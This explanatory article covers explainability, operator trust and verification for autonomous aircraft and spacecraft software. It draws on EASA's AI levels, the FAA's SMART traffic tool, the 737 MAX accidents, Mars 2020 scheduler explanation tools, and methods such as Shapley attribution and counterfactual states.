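# Explainability, Operator Trust and Verification for Autonomous Decisions in Aircraft and Spacecraft

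## What autonomous aircraft and spacecraft decide, and what must be shown about those decisions

Autonomous aircraft and spacecraft run software that chooses actions a pilot, air traffic controller or ground team would otherwise choose, such as when to climb, which route to fly or how hard to brake. Autopilots have held heading and altitude for most of the history of powered flight, but the way engineers make the software has changed. Engineers write a classical autopilot's control law themselves and can point to the line that produced a given command. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers run a training procedure to set those numbers, and nobody can simply read a rule off the result.

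Aviation authorities built their methods around software that does not learn from data. Developers start with requirements for the whole aircraft and break them down until each piece of code meets a specific requirement. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) noted that this breakdown may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data, because their behaviour depends heavily on that data. The agency also warned that operators may trust the outputs of these systems too much or too little.

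People therefore need other grounds for relying on these systems, and those grounds differ depending on their role. A pilot has seconds to judge a single recommendation. An authority that approves the system has months, but must consider every condition the system is likely to meet. An accident investigator has to reconstruct one command.

### Four kinds of decision-maker

In the simplest case, an engineer writes fixed rules for what the system does in each condition, so the same inputs always give the same output. TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that airliners still carry in 2026, works this way. It estimates how many seconds remain until another aircraft is at its closest. When that time and the vertical spacing both fall below set thresholds (15 to 35 seconds for the time, depending on altitude), it orders the crew to climb or descend, and the units on the two aircraft coordinate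 so that their orders do not clash. On 1 July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, the crew of a Tupolev received a TCAS order to climb and a controller's instruction to descend. They followed the controller and collided with a Boeing whose crew was obeying its own TCAS order to descend, and 71 people died. The TCAS orders were correct, but the procedures of the time did not clearly settle whether a crew should obey TCAS or the controller.

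A planner is software that searches for a sequence of actions that meets stated goals and constraints. For example, a satellite planner might order a day's observations so that the battery never falls below a set charge and the data can be sent during the next radio contact. An engineer can check the finished plan against the constraints without retracing the search. The airspace management system that the US regulator introduced in September 2026, described below, does this kind of planning, although its operator has published little about the method.

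A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, trained to map the vehicle's measured state to an action. Engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions in a simulator, a formula scores the outcome, and the training procedure adjusts the network towards higher scores. Learned controllers have flown in space, but so far only as experiments. On 30 October 2025, one turned a small German satellite to a commanded orientation.

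The fourth kind, language models, learn from very large amounts of text and can produce plans, code or commands in response to a written request. In December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars along waypoints that a language model had planned and engineers on Earth had then checked.

Researchers disagree about how much a language model should decide. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, argue that language models should not be used to automate consequential safety decisions, though they can help people state what they want and review evidence. They reason that a model cannot independently check its own proposals, because it has the same blind spots as when it made them, and that it can be confidently wrong in conditions it has not encountered before. They prefer a design in which learned models make proposals, a rules engine checks each consequential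 action against hard limits, and validated physics software decides. In their tests on collision risk between orbiting objects, a design of this type scored highest of five methods, ahead of language models trained specially for the task.

The team works for the company that builds the system, and a ranking on one task does not show what better language models could do. The argument from independence is stronger because it does not depend on the model's accuracy. It also applies beyond language models, since a learned controller that reports high confidence in its own braking command gives its operators the same weak assurance.

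### The airspace management system of 2026

On 21 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using an AI system to plan traffic around Washington, D.C. According to the FAA's short fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, the system analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions to predict traffic flows and possible conflicts, and it updates its planning recommendations through the day. The fact sheet describes SMART as a "planning layer" alongside existing systems. It attributes the analysis to AI but doesn't name an algorithm, so an outsider cannot tell whether the recommendations come from a search, a trained network or a mixture of methods.

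*FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including controller staffing, and lets staff consider changes hours or days ahead. It does not control aircraft. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) identifies the supplier as Air Space Intelligence, which is also providing the new core technology for the FAA's national command center.

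*FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) describes how FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's data and forward scheduling recommendations to the command center in Warrenton, Virginia. The recommendations then go to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to carry them out. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. SMART formally makes no decisions, but a recommendation that two offices have already passed along probably has some influence on the local manager, who is the person furthest from the data behind it.

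On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports. By the agency's count, the system had helped reroute 180 flights since launch, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four a day. These figures measure efficiency and can't be used to determine how many recommendations local managers rejected, or whether they were right to reject them.

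More than two dozen members of Congress had asked the FAA on 9 October to suspend the initial rollout until it answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They also wanted details of a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before going nationwide. The FAA announced the extension 50 days after launch. Ryan noted that the announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Rose (2026) reported in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* that other critics complained the system would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control.

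Grosvenor and colleagues cite SMART as evidence that aviation, space and nuclear authorities are converging on one pattern for AI in safety-critical work. Their version of the pattern has five parts:

- a validated reference that makes the decision
- an independent check on every consequential action while the system runs
- explicit handling of uncertainty and of unfamiliar inputs
- a human who can override
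- a documented life cycle

SMART is a weak example of this. The FAA's statement that controllers remain responsible for separation concerns the human's authority. It does not establish that anything independent checks the system's recommendations, or that the system can detect when a day is unlike those in its data.

### Who decides and who can intervene

EASA sorts aviation AI into four levels by the relationship between the system and its human user. The agency first set out the scale in its planning documents and restated it in September 2026.

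| Level | EASA's name | Who decides | What the human can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | The human; the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision | Works without direct interaction with the AI |
| 1 | Augmentation and assistance | The human, with AI support for information, analysis or the choice itself | Accepts, changes or ignores the support |
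| 2 | Cooperation or collaboration | The AI makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Oversees the AI and can override it |
| 3 | Advanced automation | The AI | Intervenes in real time to a limited extent, or not at all |

SMART would be at Level 1 on this scale, since people choose whether to act on each recommendation. The largest step is from Level 2 to Level 3, where the human user may be at a remote location or absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). EASA divides Level 3 into 3A, where a person can still step in when the system raises an alert, and 3B, where no person supervises. EASA's newest guidance, which covers Level 3, is also the first in its series to cover reinforcement learning. It was still a proposal in the summer of 2026, with comments due by 12 August.

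The levels describe how people and software work together, so the same software can change level without a change to its code. Spacecraft control software that a ground team monitors over a live link and can abort is at Level 2 in EASA's terms. When the spacecraft passes out of radio contact, the team can no longer intervene and the software is at Level 3. EASA has no authority over spacecraft, but its terms apply to them well enough. So does its warning that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The agency advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

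### A spacecraft approaching another

An invented case helps to keep the remaining terms apart. A small spacecraft approaches another, the target, in order to dock with it. A learned controller flies the approach. Once a second it takes in an estimate of the distance and relative velocity, which software computes from camera images, and it sets the thrusters. The mission team has imposed one safety limit. If d is the distance to the target in metres and v is the closing speed in metres per second, meaning the rate at which the distance shrinks, then at every moment

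v ≤ 0.2 + 0.002 × d

At 500 m the craft may close at up to 1.2 m/s, at 100 m at up to 0.4 m/s, and at contact at up to 0.2 m/s. These numbers are made up for illustration, but the form of the rule is sensible because it forces the craft to slow down as it gets nearer. A craft that followed the limit exactly would brake continuously, with a deceleration in m/s² of 0.002 times its current speed in m/s. At 100 m that is a very gentle 0.0008 m/s², and the last 100 m would take ln 2 ÷ 0.002, or about 347 seconds.

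The limit is a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Verification means showing, by proof, analysis or test, that the system meets its specification. Validation means checking whether a system that meets its specification also does what its users need. Suppose the controller stops the craft 60 m from the target and holds it there until the fuel runs out. The closing speed is zero, so the craft stays within the limit the whole time and passes verification. It fails validation because the team wanted it to dock but forgot to include docking in the specification.

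An explanation is information given to a person about why a system produced an output or how it behaves in general. EASA asks for explanations that cover the system's intended function, limitations and assumptions as well as its outputs, at a level of detail that suits the operational context. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually determined the output. Suppose the operator's screen shows the message "braking because closing speed is near the limit", but when engineers replay the moment in simulation with a much lower closing speed, the controller brakes just as hard. Closing speed had little effect on the braking, so the message was unfaithful even though it sounded reasonable.

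Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on the system when a mistake would have serious consequences. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system in service. Trustworthiness is how far the system deserves reliance for a given task under given conditions. When trust matches trustworthiness, the operator has calibrated trust and relies on the system when it is likely enough to be right. Overreliance is following the system when it is wrong. Underreliance is overriding it when it is right, as the Tupolev's crew did over Überlingen.

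A system can have any of these qualities without the others. For example, suppose engineers have proved that a controller will keep a craft within its speed limit for the whole approach from every starting state within that limit. On one approach, the craft halts at 80 m, drifts sideways for four minutes and then resumes, and no one on the team can explain why. The proof still holds, and the craft never exceeded the limit, but the proof is little help to the operator, who has to decide during those four minutes whether to abort.

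A one-line rule could replace the network, with the craft closing at 0.5 m/s until 50 m and at 0.2 m/s after that. Every operator would understand the rule after one reading, and the explanation would be perfectly faithful because the rule is the controller. But the rule is unsafe. The speed limit drops to 0.5 m/s at 150 m and keeps falling, so the craft would exceed it continuously from there to 50 m. Because the rule is so clear, anyone who compares it with the specification can find the fault in a minute, but someone still has to make that comparison.

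The last controller has flown 40 approaches without breaking the speed limit, and the operators have stopped watching closely. The sun was behind the camera on all 40. On the next approach the sun shines into the lens, and the image software reports a distance of 150 m when the true distance is 100 m. The controller closes at 0.5 m/s, which is allowed at 150 m but exceeds the 0.4 m/s limit at 100 m. The operators' trust was based on approaches flown in different lighting. It was also somewhat too high from the start, because even in constant lighting, 40 approaches without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

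## Specifying who needs an explanation, of what, and when

Before the craft broke its speed limit, the operators who had stopped watching the approaches needed to know only that the sun was shining into the lens. A mission team can write such a need as a requirement that specifies who needs the information, for what decision and by when, and then test whether the display meets it.

A requirement that a system be "explainable" is too vague to test on its own. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, noted that authors use "explainability" and "interpretability" in different and sometimes conflicting senses. Developers can be just as vague. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that Kairós Aeroespacial intends crews to be able to trace the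 reasoning of its cockpit assistant, which helps them compare options. A certifier would still have to ask how much of that reasoning a crew must be able to trace, and how quickly.

### From a decision to a requirement

The first step is to identify who needs an explanation. EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024), which is non-binding guidance, lists four groups: those who develop the system, those who approve it, those who use it, and those who analyse afterwards what it did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators. The developer should record each group's role, responsibilities and expertise, and what each needs explained.

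One way to find that need is to start from the decision. The team lists the person's options and looks for the fact that would make them switch from one to another. That fact belongs in the explanation, and information that would not change the decision can go elsewhere.

When the spacecraft halts at 80 m on its approach and drifts sideways, the operator can wait or abort. The operator should abort if the image software has lost the target, but waiting is reasonable if the software is still tracking it. If the craft drifts at 0.05 m/s and must stay within 15 m of its planned line, it reaches that limit after 15 ÷ 0.05 = 300 seconds. If an abort command needs 20 seconds to take effect, the operator has 280 seconds to notice the halt, understand it and decide. The team might therefore require the display to show, within 10 seconds of any unplanned halt, whether the software is still tracking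 the target and how uncertain the distance is. A tester can check this requirement with a stopwatch and a few operators.

The same exercise for the other audiences gives this table. Its times are illustrative.

| Audience | Decision | Time available | Content that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continue, hold or abort the approach | Seconds to minutes | Loss of the target, a sensor fault, or lighting outside the specified conditions |
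| Support or maintenance engineer | Fly again, or repair first | Hours to days | Which component caused the odd behaviour, and whether it has done so before |
| Development engineer | Release the controller, or retrain it | Weeks to months | Which inputs drive the braking, and where the controller performs badly |
| Certifier | Approve, restrict or refuse | Months | Behaviour across the whole range of declared conditions, including known exceptions |
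| Accident investigator | What to recommend so that the accident does not recur | Months or longer | The system's inputs and outputs in order, and what the operator saw and did |

EASA groups the last four rows together as "development & post-ops" explainability, because the people in them all want a detailed view of the system's inner workings. It treats "operational" explainability, for the end user, separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) attributes three types to EASA, with post-operation explanation as its own type. Three types fit the table better, because a development engineer can rerun the controller on any input, but an investigator depends on the data that the recorder kept.

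### Thirty seconds in a cockpit, a day on the ground

A pilot with 30 seconds to act on an alert could read about 120 words at an ordinary pace, but only by doing nothing else. In practice, an alert should be about as long as "Climb, traffic below", with room for the required action and perhaps one reason, if a different reason would call for a different action.

Issue 02 is somewhat inconsistent about explanations in time-critical situations. In its guidance on detail, EASA expects them to be concise, but in its guidance on timing, it sees no need for or benefit from giving them in real time and suggests giving them afterwards. The two passages are compatible if the crew gets most of the explanation in training. EASA calls this "latent explainability", meaning that users learn beforehand how the system works and use that knowledge to interpret what it does.

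Engineers who have a day to review a rover's drive plan can ask which routes the planner rejected, which terrain map it used and how close the path runs to a slope limit. They can also check the waypoints against the map themselves or simulate the drive, which for many questions is better than any explanation. An explanation is most useful to them when the constraints leave a choice open, for example when the plan takes a longer route for no obvious reason. If they learned that the planner was avoiding a patch of sand they know to be firm, they would change the plan.

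### EASA's five attributes

For the end user, EASA breaks explainability into five attributes that a developer can specify and an authority can assess.

Understandability means that the user perceives the explanation correctly, grasps it in the context of the task and can act on it. Relevance means that the user can use it to judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. EASA suggests six kinds of content that might help: the goal of the action, the assumptions and context behind the training, the reasoning or the weight of each factor, the circumstances the system considered, any trade-off, such as between risk and cost, and the sources of the data. For the sun-glare approach, the data source matters most, because an operator who knows that the distance comes from the camera alone, and that the camera faces the sun, has grounds to stop.

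EASA wants an explanation's level of abstraction, meaning its amount of detail, to depend on the user's expertise, the situation and the user's general trust in the system, since users who distrust the system may ask for more detail than those who trust it. Adjusting detail to trust is risky because an operator who trusts the system too much would get the shortest explanations, despite having the most to learn from longer ones. A safer rule would set a minimum content for each decision and let users add to it. EASA does ask that users be able to get extra detail on request and, where the system allows customisation, control the level of detail.

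Timeliness covers when the explanation arrives. EASA's example is a system that can lower an aircraft's landing gear. The crew should know before the system acts, because lowering the gear changes the aircraft's performance. Other explanations can come during the action or after it.

EASA covers validity in a single sentence, asking the developer to ensure that the explanation is valid for each output relevant to the task. It provides an anticipated means of compliance, a description of how a developer could satisfy the objective, for understandability, relevance, detail and timing, but not for validity. A developer could fully satisfy those other four attributes and still mislead the operator, because an unfaithful message, like the one about closing speed, can be clear, brief, on time and apparently relevant.

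### Confidence, operating conditions and records

Several of EASA's objectives concern the system's condition rather than the reasons for its outputs. The system should indicate the level of confidence in its output, based on measurement or a calculation of uncertainty. It should also monitor whether its inputs stay within its operational design domain (ODD), the operating conditions its developers specified. Other monitors compare the outputs with the expected performance and the confidence level with a set minimum.

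EASA wants the input monitor to cover both range and distribution. In the sun-glare approach, a range check alone would miss the problem because the image software reports 150 m, which is in the middle of the permitted range. A monitor that compares the camera image with the training images could flag the glare, because similar images were rare or absent in training. The network's own confidence figure might stay high despite the glare.

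Users also need a procedure for responding to warnings. EASA therefore asks developers to include in users' training what to do when a monitor indicates low confidence or unfamiliar conditions. It also asks developers to alert users to unsafe conditions early enough for them to act.

The results of this monitoring go into the record. EASA distinguishes three uses for recorded data. The airline or other operating organisation uses it to monitor the safety of daily operations, the developer uses it to check whether conditions in service are drifting from those assumed in design, and investigators use it to reconstruct accidents. Investigators need the record to contain the sequence of inputs and outputs and to show where communication between system and user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the workstation. On an aircraft, the record must be stored in memory that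 survives a crash. A spacecraft team usually cannot recover the wreckage, so its record is limited to what the radio link had the capacity to transmit.

A record of inputs and outputs shows only what happened and in what order. To find out why, engineers also need the exact version of the network that was running at the time. They can then replay the decision and change one input at a time.

### What the 737 MAX crews lacked

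Two accidents with conventional software show what happens when these needs go unmet. Boeing had given the 737 MAX an automatic function called MCAS, which followed fixed rules and pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high relative to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS had relied on a single sensor whose readings were wrong (Associated Press, *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, 2019). On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after MCAS again activated wrongly, killing all 157 people aboard.

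The Lion Air crew lacked what EASA calls latent explainability. Boeing had left MCAS out of the aircraft manuals and pilot training. The Indonesian report, quoted in The Independent, concluded that this omission made it difficult for the crew to diagnose the problem and apply the right procedure.

Maintenance staff also lacked information. The sensor had already malfunctioned the day before the accident, when a third pilot travelling on the flight deck helped to deal with it. *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (The Jakarta Post, 2019) reported the investigators' finding that Boeing had not correctly developed the indicator for this error. The crew therefore could not document the error, and nothing directed maintenance staff to the miscalibrated sensor.

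The crews received many alerts during the flights. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined both accidents in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It was concerned that the pilots had not responded as Boeing's safety assessments assumed they would, and that FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. According to the report, as quoted in Aerospace America, the alerts could add to the pilots' workload, and together they did not prompt the crews to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Boeing had not tested pilots' reactions to the full set of alerts before the aircraft entered service.

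One more message on the display might therefore have made things worse. The crews needed a single diagnosis instead of several symptoms, and they needed to know beforehand that MCAS existed. Even that might not have been enough, since Boeing and the FAA had sent airlines a procedure for this failure in November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash. Boeing later changed the design as well as the manuals and training. The redesigned MCAS acts only if two sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and stays weak enough for pilots to override with the control column.

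### Whether verified performance is enough

Some engineers would argue instead that Boeing should have built and verified MCAS properly, and that explanations are a poor substitute. On this view, if tests and proofs show that a system works, its users don't need explanations. Collision avoidance offers some support. After Überlingen, aviation authorities fixed the problem by making it clear that crews must follow TCAS over a controller's instruction, a rule crews can obey without understanding the system's calculation. EASA partly agrees, since it regards explainability as impractical without prior confidence in the system's performance.

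But people use explanations for tasks that verification does not cover. An operator who can override the system must know when to do so. An engineer must find the faulty part, and an investigator must work out why one command went wrong even though the system passed its tests. Verification also does not catch a requirement that nobody wrote down. An engineer who examined what drove the controller that parked 60 m from its target might have found the missing requirement before launch.

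However, the need to override is a weaker argument for explanations than it looks. Much of what an operator needs to override is a warning that conditions have left the ODD or that a sensor has failed. Someone who thinks verified performance is enough can accept such warnings, because the verification never covered those conditions. The two sides disagree about whether the system should explain individual outputs within the verified conditions. An operator with 30 seconds probably gains little from those explanations. Engineers and investigators gain more, because they have time to check an explanation and their job is to find what the tests missed.

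### When nobody is supervising

Issue 02 exempts Level 3B systems from operational explanations. EASA reasons that these systems are unsupervised and so have no end user who would need one. It still expects explanations for developers, certifiers and investigators at every level.

Issue 02 gave no detailed guidance on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. EASA's proposed Issue 03, from June 2026, adds that guidance and also covers symbolic AI (software that reasons from explicit rules and facts). According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the opening chapters, the proposal keeps the division between operational and development explainability. For Level 3, it also adds remote oversight, by a person who responds to alerts, and delegated oversight, by an independent technical system that monitors in place of a person.

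When oversight is delegated to a monitoring system, the controller has to supply confidence values, sensor status and the boundaries of the ODD in a form the system can compare with limits, rather than in sentences. Issue 02 defines explainability as a capability to inform a human, so these signals would not count as explanations when only software receives them, even though the safety of the flight may depend on them.

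The end user is also often absent only temporarily. Suppose the spacecraft passes behind the Earth for 40 minutes and, while out of contact, stops its approach and backs away to 200 m. When contact returns, the team has perhaps eight minutes to decide whether to let it try again. The team was not supervising during the retreat, so under EASA's Level 3B reasoning it would get no operational explanation for that period. The full record would be useful to an investigator, but nobody can read it in eight minutes. The team needs a short account of why the spacecraft backed away, and someone has to write that requirement before launch.

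## Producing explanations from planners, learned controllers and vision networks

How engineers explain why the spacecraft backed away depends on the kind of software that made the decision. With a planner, they can change a constraint and run the search again, but they have to infer the reasons for a learned controller's decision from how its output changes when its inputs change.

### Planners: forcing the alternative into the plan

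People who question a plan usually have another plan in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues showed automatically generated plans to 15 people and collected 168 questions. About 90 percent took the form "why A rather than B?". Participants most often asked why the plan included a certain action at all.

A contrastive explanation answers such a question by comparing the plan with the alternative. The software turns the question into a constraint, such as "the plan must include B", adds it to the planning problem and reruns the planner. If the new plan scores worse on the planner's objective, the difference is the reason for leaving B out. If no plan can include B, the explanation is the constraint that B would break.

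For example, a hypothetical satellite has 80 watt-hours (Wh) in its battery, which must never fall below 50 Wh. Photographing a port uses 15 Wh, photographing a volcano uses 10 Wh, and sending the data to Earth uses 10 Wh. The planner schedules the port and a transmission at noon, which leaves 55 Wh. An operator asks why it left out the volcano.

If the plan must include the volcano, transmitting at noon would take the battery down to 45 Wh, below its 50 Wh limit. The planner therefore moves the transmission to the next radio contact, at 13:30. The two photographs take the battery down to 55 Wh, the solar panels raise it to 67 Wh by 13:30, and the transmission leaves it at 57 Wh. The explanation is that including the volcano delays the data by 90 minutes. If the data must arrive by noon, no plan can include both photographs, and the explanation is that the battery would fall 5 Wh below its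 limit.

Each question requires one more run of the planner. Krarup and colleagues tested this on 12 benchmark problems, including work schedules for the crew of the International Space Station. The median extra planning time was under four seconds on every problem. But in 86 of 840 cases the planner found no plan within the time allowed, usually three minutes. The user's question then remains unanswered, because running out of time doesn't prove that no plan exists.

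On the harder problems, many of the forced plans were better than the originals, even though the researchers generated the questions at random. Planners often stop at a good plan without finding the best one, so an operator who asks "why not B?" may discover that B was the better choice. The software should allow for this when it presents the result.

Newer tools can find a conflict before anyone proposes an alternative. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to compute minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can meet together, although a plan could meet the rest if the user dropped any one. The satellite's three goals (port, volcano, data by noon) form such a set. The solver also computes what the user would have to give up, which here is any one of the three. The number of these sets can grow exponentially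 with the number of goals, so the software has to select which ones to show.

### The tools for the Mars 2020 scheduler

NASA's Perseverance rover has used an onboard scheduler as part of its primary operations since 5 October 2023. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how the scheduler takes activities in order of priority and gives each one a time that satisfies the constraints, without looking ahead or going back. This can produce worse schedules, but it reduces the load on a slow processor that the scheduler shares with other flight software. The scheduler can also leave out an activity because one it considered earlier took the time slot, even if a different order would have fitted both.

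*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes Crosscheck, a ground tool that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built to explain such failures. Crosscheck first looks for the earliest point in the priority order at which the missing activity would already fail to fit. It reruns the scheduler with about half of the activities, then tries fewer if the missing activity still fails and more if it fits. With 40 activities, this takes about six runs. The search works because the scheduler never moves an activity once it has placed it, so each further activity normally leaves less room. Science planners can then ignore all activities after the point Crosscheck finds, since changing them would not help.

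Crosscheck next works out which constraints caused the failure. For each constraint, it lists the times when the activity would satisfy it. If every constraint has some allowed times, it checks whether pairs of constraints share any of them, then groups of three, and so on until it finds the smallest group with no time in common. Suppose a set of photographs must start before noon and can only follow a drive, but the drive ends at 13:00. Crosscheck would report those two constraints, and the planner could widen the time window or move the drive. In theory the work grows exponentially with the number of constraints, but in realistic plans the conflicting groups never had more than three members.

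Energy shortages need a different explanation, because many activities drain the battery together. Crosscheck ranks every activity before a chosen time by the energy used. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the top two entries are heating for the rover's driving system (about 232 Wh) and for its arm (about 162 Wh). The scheduler adds heating automatically, so a science planner might not have thought of either.

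The developers held weekly sessions with the science planners and reported that in most cases users could tell what to change from Crosscheck's notes alone. People without a background in scheduling found some of the terms unfamiliar. The feedback was informal, and the developers did not measure how well the planners would have done without the tool. Crosscheck explains only what this scheduler did, so the team would need a planner that searches more widely to learn whether any valid schedule could include the activity.

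Decisions made on Mars are harder to explain because the radio link has limited capacity. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that the rover sends back snapshots of its schedule with the initial and final conditions. A diagnostic tool on Earth then reruns the onboard code from the same initial conditions and produces a full trace of each step. The scheduler ran about 16 times per Martian day on average, and up to 55 times, and had run 6,917 times in total by 29 January 2025.

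*Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) describes the mission's ground tools, which still included Crosscheck in February 2025. A dashboard shows how the schedule changed during the day, and another tool redraws the original plan with the times from the latest data the rover has sent. The team on Earth needs this because the rover may have done things at quite different times from those planned.

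### Methods for learned controllers

Researchers have developed several ways to explain a trained controller, and each answers a different question about it.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley attribution | How much did each input contribute to this command? | Many runs of the network, and a baseline for comparison |
| Counterfactual state | What would have had to be different for the controller to act otherwise? | A search through states that could really occur |
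| Reward decomposition | Which goal was the controller pursuing, and at what cost to the others? | Separate predictions for each goal, usually built in during training |
| Distillation | What general rules does it roughly follow? | A large set of recorded decisions |
| Behaviour summary | What does it do when its choice matters most? | Recordings, and time to watch them |

Shapley values come from game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a payoff among players. Here the inputs are the players and the controller's output is the payoff. The score of input i is

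φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and n is the total number of inputs. The term f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all others have baseline values. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

Suppose the docking spacecraft is 100 m from its target and closing at 0.38 m/s, just under its limit of 0.4 m/s, and the controller brakes at 60 percent of full thrust. As a baseline, engineers choose 300 m and 0.30 m/s, where it does not brake at all. They also run two mixed cases. At 100 m and 0.30 m/s the controller brakes at 30 percent, and at 300 m and 0.38 m/s it brakes at 10 percent. With two inputs, the formula is a simple average:

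- distance: ½ × [(30 − 0) + (60 − 10)] = 40
- closing speed: ½ × [(10 − 0) + (60 − 30)] = 20

Distance therefore accounts for 40 of the 60 points and closing speed for 20. The engineers could instead have chosen a baseline of 100 m and 0.10 m/s, where the controller does not brake either. Distance would then be the same in both states, so it would score zero and closing speed would score 60. Both results are correct, because each is measured against a different baseline. A display that shows the scores without the baseline could easily mislead an operator.

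An exact calculation needs one run for every subset of inputs, so two inputs need 4 runs, ten need 1,024 and 30 need over a billion. Software therefore usually estimates the scores from a sample of subsets. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways of doing this based on SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. One works on any model and the other only on neural networks. Researchers are still trying to reduce the computation required, which is the subject of *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

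A counterfactual state is a slightly altered version of the situation in which the system would have decided differently. Finding one can give the mission team the short account it needed after the spacecraft backed away behind the Earth. Suppose the record shows that the reported distance dropped from 95 m to 60 m within one second. The craft was closing at 0.3 m/s, so it can only have moved about 30 cm. Engineers correct the false readings, replay the approach, and find that the controller would have continued. They can then tell the team in one sentence that the craft retreated because its distance reading jumped, and that it would otherwise have continued. With eight minutes to decide, the team knows to check the camera before trying again.

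The search is harder when inputs depend on each other, because changing only one may describe a situation that cannot occur. Controllers that work directly from images are the hardest case. Olson and colleagues (2021) dealt with this in video games by training a second network to generate realistic altered frames. Several equally small changes may also each be enough to alter the decision, and the software then has to choose which to show.

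Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues introduced in 2019, explains a decision through the goals of the training. An air traffic agent might lose points for letting aircraft get close, for leaving the planned route and for giving too many instructions. Training normally teaches the agent to predict only the total. With reward decomposition, it learns a separate prediction for each part. Suppose it expects these scores:

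| Action | Separation | Route | Instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the aircraft | −1 | −3 | −2 | −6 |
| Do nothing | −9 | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent turns the aircraft because it predicts a gain of 8 points on separation and a loss of only 4 on the rest. An engineer can use these numbers to check whether the agent's priorities are right. However, they are the agent's own predictions, so they would also be wrong if it had misjudged the traffic.

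Distillation means training a simple model to imitate a complex one. A well-known early method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018. VIPER first records the network's decisions and fits a decision tree to them. It then lets the tree control the system, records the states that result, and adds them to the data with the actions the network would have chosen. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would have serious consequences, and fits a new tree. After several rounds, it keeps the best tree. The repetition matters because a tree that makes small mistakes soon reaches states that the network never visited.

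*ReShap* (2026) omits this loop. It runs the trained controller, calculates Shapley values for each state, and fits decision trees and linear models to all the recorded decisions. The paper correctly describes this data as consistent with the controller "by construction", but the fitted tree can still disagree with the controller. Omitting the loop is reasonable if engineers only want to describe what the controller normally does, but it would be risky if they wanted the tree to fly the craft.

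Behaviour summaries let a person watch selected moments from many runs. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method by Dan and Ofra Amir, selects the states where the agent's value estimates for its best and worst actions differ most. An operator could watch ten such moments from the spacecraft's 40 approaches in a few minutes. But the sun was behind the camera in all 40, so no summary of them could show how the craft behaves in glare.

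### Two air traffic agents

Researchers have applied few of these methods to air traffic control. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* covers a very simple case, in which one simulated aircraft has to cross a 40-by-40-nautical-mile square without entering a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step, a neural network chooses between turning 5 degrees left or right and flying straight. Its six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, its heading, its distance from the target and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

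The explanation is a bar chart of the network's sensitivity to each input. For each step, the researchers calculated how much the score of the best action would change if each input changed slightly. In their sample flight, the zone's coordinates had the highest bars as the aircraft passed the zone, and distance from the target had the highest bar near the end. They interpret this as the agent shifting its attention from safety to its goal.

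The charts are weaker evidence than that. In the environment the researchers describe, the zone stays in the same place, so the network could not learn how to respond if the zone moved. A high bar for the zone's coordinates therefore measures the network's response to a change that was absent from its training. The method also explains the score of the best action, but an input could raise the scores of all three actions equally without affecting the choice. The researchers did not ask air traffic controllers to evaluate the charts. They planned to add reward decomposition and counterfactual explanations later.

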